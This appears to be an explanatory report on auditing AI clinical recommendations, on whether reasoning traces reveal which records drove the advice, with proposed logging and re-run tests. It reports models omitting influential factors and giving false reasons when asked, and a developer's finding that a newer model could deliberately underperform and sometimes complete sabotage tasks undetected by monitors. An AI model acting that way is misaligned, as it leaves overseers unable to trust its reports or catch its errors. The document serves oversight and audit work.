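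METR also found a weakness in earlier hint studies, which often inferred that a model had used a hint when its answer changed from wrong to right. When METR ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on the same science questions without hints, the model got 52 questions wrong on the first run and answered 16 of those correctly on the second. A model can therefore switch to the right answer by chance, in which case it has no hint use to report.

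### Why a routine recommendation may not qualify

METR's main result depends on a lenient standard. A trace passed if it showed every major step in working out the clue, even if the model misstated where the clue came from. In METR's example, a model that says it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23, passes because its trace shows the arithmetic. When METR checked instead whether the models mentioned the clue, they did not reliably do so, even when the clue was complex. An auditor looking for a retrieved record needs this stricter standard, because she has to know which record to open.

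The prompts also pushed the models hard to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual. METR itself warns that simple influences, such as a model taking a protected characteristic into account when it reviews a CV, may be undetectable in a trace.

The old emergency note is a simple influence of this kind. The words "drug-seeking" can make a model less likely to recommend an opioid without any calculation. A rationale that omitted the note would not look odd, because a moderate pain score and clear imaging are believable reasons for refusing an opioid. A record is more likely to appear in the trace if the system has to work something out from it. If the system had to add up doses from six prescriptions to see whether the patient was already taking too much, the trace would probably contain the sum.

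### A hard diagnosis that still left out the patient's sex

Bürger and colleagues found that rationales can leave out what mattered even when the task as a whole requires written steps. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, patient records with 22 items, including sex, medicines and laboratory results, and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They analysed cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, so it could not have chosen that diagnosis before it began writing.

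They then deleted one item at a time and sampled up to 2,000 traces for each version. From the share of correct answers with and without the item, they calculated

minimum share influenced = (correct with the item − correct without it) ÷ correct with the item.

If the model were right in 50% of runs with the patient's sex and 40% without it, sex would have influenced at least 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, of the correct answers. The share could be higher, because sex may also have influenced answers that the model would have reached from other evidence anyway.

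The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average, and an item called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either as part of the reasoning. Models often copied out all the patient's details at the start, but Bürger and colleagues did not count that as disclosure. An auditor who searched such a trace for the word "female" would find it and might wrongly conclude that the model had explained how the patient's sex affected its answer.

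The researchers also checked whether the patient's sex affected the answer only at the last moment. They took reasoning traces written without that information, froze the model's internal state at the point where the answer settled, and then revealed the patient's sex. Revealing it then produced only about 7% of the full effect. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, although the text rarely showed it.

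Bürger and colleagues do not determine the cause. The model may have applied different normal ranges to men and women, which would be medically appropriate, but left this out of its rationale. Sex may have biased the reasoning slightly at many points, or the model may have taken sex into account internally without writing it down.

These findings conflict with those of METR and Emmons less than it seems. In METR's test, the model needed written steps to work out the clue itself. In the thyroid test, it needed them to reach a diagnosis, but perhaps not to account for the patient's sex. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become informative when a model has to devote many consecutive steps to the factor in question. Their experiments did not require that many, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters.

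Even when a model needs a long reasoning trace to reach its recommendation, the trace may omit some of the factors that influenced the recommendation. An auditor has to ask whether the model would have needed to reason at length about the particular record.

### Leading models in late 2026

The 2025 evidence for informative traces came from models that developers have since replaced. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can better control what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The accompanying model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

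The finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. In those tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. It suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning, and reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

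OpenAI's statement does not cover how often Astra omits a clinic note or a judgment when nobody has told it to hide anything. But an assurance based on a model's tendency to write out its reasons has to be checked again for each model, and OpenAI reports a change for the worse with Astra. It concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the trace.

Design changes could make traces even less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text repeatedly through the same layers. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra's own traces than about other companies extending the technique until reasoning became completely opaque.

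### People also misreport their reasons

Psychologists have found similar omissions in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by naming a cause that seems plausible, not by observing their own thinking.

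Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that experiments of this kind expect people to notice something they cannot see under the experimental design. A person who sees only one arrangement of stockings cannot compare it with another, so her failure to name the effect of position does not show that she generally lacks insight into her reasons. The same applies to a model that receives only one version of a patient's file.

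The comparison is a reason not to treat an incomplete rationale as proof of deceit. A doctor who wrote her own note might also have left out the old remark, since it could have influenced her without her knowing. But the comparison does not make the system's rationale better evidence or excuse a hospital or vendor from checking it. An auditor with a complete copy of the input and access to the same model can delete the remark and repeat the decision, which is not possible with a doctor because she cannot forget the patient and decide again.

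## What would an auditor have to keep and re-run to find out?

Reading the rationale, or asking the system to explain itself, takes far less work than re-running old cases with records removed. But readers often follow a recommendation that comes with a well-written reason, whether or not the recommendation is right, and models often give a false reason when asked to explain an answer.

### Reading the rationale

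*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 228 people screened 48 competition entries. They worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, or with the recommendation and written reasons for it. The recommendations improved the quality of screening. Adding reasons made the screeners follow the recommendations more often but did not improve quality further.

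Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in a later version of the research, the AI's reasons led people to overrule it less often when it was wrong. People given the reasons also rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have passed.

The entries were proposals on health equity, judged on both factual and subjective criteria. An earlier paper on the same trial, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports that written reasons made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI on the subjective criteria but had no detectable extra effect on the factual ones. A reviewer of the opioid case might likewise check the pain score against the chart but accept a fluent paragraph about whether the patient's pain seems genuine.

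Skin diagnosis has clearer right answers. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without a diagnosis from an image classifier, which was wrong about two of them.

| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
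|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| A heat map of the image | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| A written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

A separate model, GPT-4V, was given the classifier's diagnosis and generated an explanation supporting it, so the explanation could not show how the classifier had worked. When the classifier mistook a mole for melanoma, the explanation described the mole's two halves as not matching, a standard warning sign of melanoma. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's medical engineering institute (IMES) summarizes the study and adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

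An auditor of clinical systems probably knows more than those participants. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin condition in a photograph. Medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on this task, which is evidence that expertise helps. Wrong AI diagnoses barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, but this is weaker evidence because their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

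Explanations can also help experts find mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several explanation formats in an experiment with physicians. Step-by-step reasoning improved the physicians' diagnoses by 7.2% over the model's answer alone, and the researchers conclude that it helped the physicians find and correct the model's errors.

An auditor who wants to know whether the advice was right therefore has some reason to read the rationale. But none of these experiments asked participants to work out what drove the advice. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a test that comes closer. Participants read a model's reasoning and choose which of four earlier steps, if removed, would change a later step. Only one choice is correct, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

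A hospital could adapt this test for its own auditors. It would show them a stored rationale and four retrieved records, and ask them to pick the one whose removal had changed the advice. If they did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, the hospital would know not to rely on their reading of the rationales.

### Asking the system why

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a reason and tested what models wrote about it. They gave three open-weight models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists.

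The researchers then wrote the start of the model's reasoning trace, including a reason to leave Einstein out, and let the model continue. The reason was either extreme (the model hated humans) or plausible (pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name). Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

| Model | Extreme reason: usual item still listed | Extreme reason: disclosed when asked | Plausible reason: usual item still listed | Plausible reason: disclosed when asked |
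|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |

The planted reasons clearly caused the models to omit the usual item, since it had appeared in over 99% of lists before. When asked about the omission, the models often gave a false reason instead, such as the need for a diversity of scientific fields.

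The disclosure rates come from 30,000 follow-up questions and are probably too low. An answer counted only if it repeated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. The paper also describes the follow-up inconsistently. In one passage, the researchers ask only when the model has dropped the usual item. In another, they ask after all 30,000 altered runs, including those where Einstein was still on the list, so the model had no omission to explain. If the second description is right, DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed the plausible reason in up to 63% of the relevant cases (35.3 ÷ 56.4).

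A retrieved record also takes a different route to the model, through the prompt rather than the model's own trace. In one case study, Hao and colleagues planted text in the prompt directing DeepSeek-R1 to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list of presidents. When the text was in the user's message, the model's explanation cited the user's instruction. When the same text was in the system's standing instructions, the explanation cited a made-up historical criterion. One example can't establish a pattern, but where a developer places retrieved records in the prompt might affect whether the model's explanation mentions using them.

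The follow-up question in the experiment named the missing item. To do the same with the opioid advice, an auditor would already have to suspect the old emergency note. Even then, the model might confirm the note's influence only because her question suggested it. She could check for this by asking the same question about a record whose removal had not changed the advice. Consulting a second model would add little, because models often give the same answer but different reasons for it.

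### What the log has to hold

To repeat a recommendation with one thing changed, the auditor needs everything that produced it the first time.

| What to keep | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, including the standing instructions | Repeat the run, then edit a copy |
| The text of every retrieved extract, with its source, version, search rank and place in the prompt | Remove one record, find its duplicates, and see whether staff have since changed the original |
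| The search query, the version of the index, and the records that ranked just too low | Look for missing evidence and add it |
| The exact model version, its settings and the version of the surrounding software | Rule out a change of system as the cause of a different answer |
| The raw reasoning trace, or the provider's summary labelled as a summary | Compare the trace with the reasons on screen |
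| The system's original output, and each human edit with its author and time | Separate the system's reasons from the doctor's |

An auditor needs a longer log for a system that works in several steps. Wang and colleagues say the records of a run can also include tool calls and their results, memory reads and writes, and messages between agents.

The log should also list records the search ranked too low to include, such as the pain clinic's letter in the opioid case. If it lists the next twenty records in the ranking, the auditor can add the letter to the prompt and see whether the advice changes. Otherwise she has to rebuild the search index as it was on the day of the advice.

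The auditor also has to decide whether to re-run both the search and the model, or only the model. Deleting a record from the prompt and re-running only the model is the right test of whether the rationale was complete. Deleting the record from a copy of the index and re-running both is more useful to a hospital considering whether to remove old remarks from its files.

### "The model received the note" and "the note changed the advice"

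Even a complete log proves only that a record was in the input, and an audit's wording should reflect that. An auditor can use the log of the opioid case to show that the model received the old note. To show that the note changed the advice, she would have to re-run the case without it and get different advice. "The system considered the note" could mean either, and a patient or a judge would probably think it means that the note changed the advice.

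Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between two descriptions of a run. One records the steps and what led to what, while the other records which evidence supports or contradicts each statement. Runs that worked differently can look identical in the second description. For example, two runs might both link "no fracture" to the imaging report, although only one had the old note in its input.

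They also allow for "candidate" links, which mark a record that may have contributed to a statement because content could have passed from one to the other, though nobody has recorded that the record supports the statement. An auditor could use these links to choose which records to remove first.

### An invented audit of 200 cases

Suppose a hospital audits a system that advises for or against a drug. The auditor picks 200 past recommendations at random, each with eight retrieved records.

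The auditor first runs every case five times unchanged, which takes 1,000 runs. If a case never reproduces the logged advice, either the log is incomplete or the system has changed, and she can't learn anything about the original decision by removing records from that case. If the logged advice comes back in three runs out of five, the case was close and needs more runs.

Next she removes one record at a time. With eight records in each of 200 cases, she makes 1,600 removals, and she runs the system five times for each, or 8,000 runs in total. She counts the advice as changed if at least three of the five runs give advice that differs from the logged advice.

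Some of these changes will be accidents. The table shows how many to expect if none of the 1,600 removals had any real effect.

| How often an unedited run goes against the logged advice | False changes, if three of five runs must differ | False changes, if four of five must differ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| 10% | 14 | About 1 |
| 20% | 93 | 11 |

If a system's recommendation reverses in a fifth of its runs, chance alone could therefore produce most of the audit's findings. Requiring four out of five runs to agree prevents most false changes but misses more real ones. If removing a record reverses the recommendation in 30% of runs, and unedited runs never vary, the looser rule detects the effect 16% of the time and the stricter rule 3%.

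A better remedy is to use the looser rule first and then test each apparent change again, with perhaps 20 new runs with the record and 20 without it. Suppose 120 removals pass this second test. The auditor now reads the rationales and finds that they name 45 of the 120 records. The other 75 are material omissions:

75 ÷ 120 = 62.5%.

This is the share of influential records that the rationales left out. The share of recommendations with at least one omission depends on how the 75 omitted records are spread. They could all come from as few as ten cases or from 75 different ones, so that share is between 5% and 37.5%. The hospital should report both figures, because a patient will want to know the chance that her own rationale is incomplete.

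The same runs also test the records named in the rationales. If the rationales named 300 records in total, removing 255 of them did not change the advice. The system may not have used those 255, or the file may have contained enough other evidence to support the same advice.

### How certain is the 62.5%?

If the 120 records were independent, the usual formula for a sample percentage would give a 95% range of about 54% to 71%. But several records may come from the same case and share one rationale. A rationale that mentions only one laboratory result omits everything else that mattered, so it can produce three omissions at once.

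A standard correction reduces the count to the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Here n is the number of influential records, m is the number of those records in each case, and ρ measures how alike the records in one case are, from 0 (no more alike than records from different cases) to 1 (either all named or all omitted). If the 120 records came from 40 cases with three each, and ρ were 0.5, the effective number would be 120 ÷ 2 = 60, and the range would widen to about 50% to 75%.

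In a real audit, the number of influential records will differ from case to case. When it does, the auditor can draw 200 cases at random from her 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the percentage. After she repeats this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the results gives a range that takes the shared rationales into account. She has to draw whole cases, because drawing individual records would ignore the shared rationales.

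Neither method helps if the cases are unrepresentative. An audit of complaints, for example, might find more omissions than an audit of ordinary recommendations. Cases from a single clinic may also share a template or contain copied notes, which would make 200 of them less informative than 200 independent cases.

### What single removals miss

Removing one record at a time misses records that matter only in combination, such as two copies of the same remark. Testing every pair would add 28 altered inputs per case, or 28,000 runs in total at five runs per input.

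The auditor can get a partial answer with far fewer runs by removing all the records that the rationale does not name at the same time, rather than separately. This takes only 1,000 runs for the 200 cases. If four notes say "drug-seeking" and the rationale mentions none of them, she removes all four. If the advice then changes, something outside the rationale mattered, and she can search that case more closely.

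The shortcut can miss records that influenced the advice, because the effects of an unmentioned record that favours the drug and another that counts against it could cancel out when both are removed. Removing six or seven of eight records also makes the prompt unusually short, which might change the advice by itself. Replacing them with neutral records of similar length would reduce that problem.

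### Systems in which the reasons produce the result

A developer can avoid part of this work by building the system so that its final step can use only the stated reasons. In one such design, a language model turns the patient's file into a few entries on a form, and an ordinary program applies written rules to those entries.

Suppose the rule is to offer an opioid if the pain score is at least 6 and the patient has no history of misuse. The model reads the five extracts in the opioid case and enters a pain score of 6 and "yes" for a history of misuse. The program refuses the opioid and prints both entries as its reasons. Those entries produced the refusal, and the doctor can confirm this by changing "yes" to "no" and seeing the program offer the opioid. She also learns that the history of misuse affected the decision, which the original rationale omitted.

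But the "yes" is based on one remark a clinician wrote six years ago. The model classified "drug-seeking" as a history of misuse, and the program cannot check that classification. If its input had included the pain clinic's letter, the model might have entered "no". The form therefore accurately shows how the program used the entries, but not how the model chose them.

The VA's blood pressure sheets show that errors at this early stage can be common. The developer could require the model to cite a source for each entry, but those citations would need testing too.

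Written rules may also reduce accuracy, as the formal solver did in the experiment on contract clauses. The loss might be acceptable for a benefit claim, where the law already sets the conditions. It is harder to accept for questions such as whether a patient's pain is getting worse, for which nobody has written a rule.

Another design uses two models. The first selects a few passages from the file, and the second receives only those passages and gives the advice. If the second model never received the old emergency note, it cannot have used it, so an auditor can rule out a direct effect without further runs.

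The note can still have an indirect effect. Suppose the physiotherapist's letter says that the man walks without a limp and that pain wakes him most nights. The old note might lead the first model to select the sentence about walking when it would otherwise have selected the one about sleep. The second model would then advise against the opioid because of that sentence. The stored passage would accurately record what the second model had read, but the log of that step would contain no sign of the note's influence.

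Both designs make the audit smaller. The auditor can remove a record and repeat the first step, and she needs to repeat the second only if the form entries or the selected passages change. A hospital that buys such a system should ask for the complete input to the first step, because an influence can still go unrecorded there.

### What it would cost

The first pass of the hypothetical audit takes 9,000 runs. If each run used 5,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, at assumed prices of $5 and $25 per million tokens, the runs would cost $675. Longer files and repeated tests could multiply that several times, but staff would still cost much more. Two clinicians could need a week to read 200 rationales and decide whether each names the records that mattered. Someone also has to build the software that replays a case.

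Storage is also cheap. A 5,000-token prompt takes up roughly 20 kilobytes as plain text, so a million of them would fit on a memory stick.

Cost is a stronger objection to testing every recommendation than to testing a sample. A hospital could run the full procedure on a few hundred cases each time the model changes, and otherwise re-run individual cases when patients appeal.

### Patient data in the log

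A log that contains every prompt is a second copy of many patients' files, and a thief or a curious employee could read it. It may also keep text that the hospital has corrected elsewhere. If the man with back pain persuades the hospital to delete the words "drug-seeking" from his record, the log will still contain those words.

The hospital could store a pointer to the exact version of each document, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the text. The auditor would assemble the prompt from the record system when she needed it. This keeps the sensitive text in one place, but the record system must retain old versions, because deleting one would make the case impossible to replay.

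For cases under appeal, keeping a full copy with few authorised readers and a fixed deletion date seems safer. The auditor can run the tests inside the hospital's own systems or under the contract that already covers the model. Wang and colleagues list auditing that protects privacy among the unsolved research problems, so a hospital is unlikely to find a finished product for it.

### When the model no longer exists

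A complaint may arrive two years after the recommendation, when the provider has withdrawn the model. Re-running the case on the model's successor would show what influences the successor. If the old note changes the successor's advice, it is more plausible that the note also affected the old model, but the re-run doesn't establish that it did.

An open-weight model avoids this difficulty because the hospital can keep the file and run it again years later. With a hosted model, the hospital has to test before the provider withdraws the version it used. It could repeat a random sample of cases every month and test every refusal of an important treatment within days, when the same version is probably still available. Its contract could also require the provider to give notice before withdrawing a model, to leave time for final tests.

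Without such tests, an auditor of an old case can still report what the model received and how often that model's rationales left out influential records in earlier audits. That rate would give a tribunal reason not to rely on the rationale, although it could not show what happened in the case being audited.

### When the vendor controls the system

Many hospitals and law firms buy a finished product and never see its prompt. Vendors may regard their instructions and search methods as trade secrets. Buyers also have no standard score to ask for, because none of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues catalogued tests the whole chain from source to recommendation.

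An auditor can test the effect of a record without seeing the prompt. The vendor could provide a replay function that takes a case number and a list of records to leave out, and returns the new advice. The buyer would have to trust that the function used the same system as the original run, but she could partly check this by including cases where she already knows that a record matters, such as an allergy note that rules out a drug. If leaving out that note changed nothing, she would have reason to doubt the replay.

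If the vendor refuses, the buyer can enter invented patients in a test copy of the product. She might enter 50 pairs of files, identical except that one file in each pair contains an old remark about drug-seeking, and compare the advice and rationales. This tests the search step and the model together, and needs only ordinary access to the product. It can show that such remarks change the advice without appearing in the rationales, though not whether this happened to a real patient.
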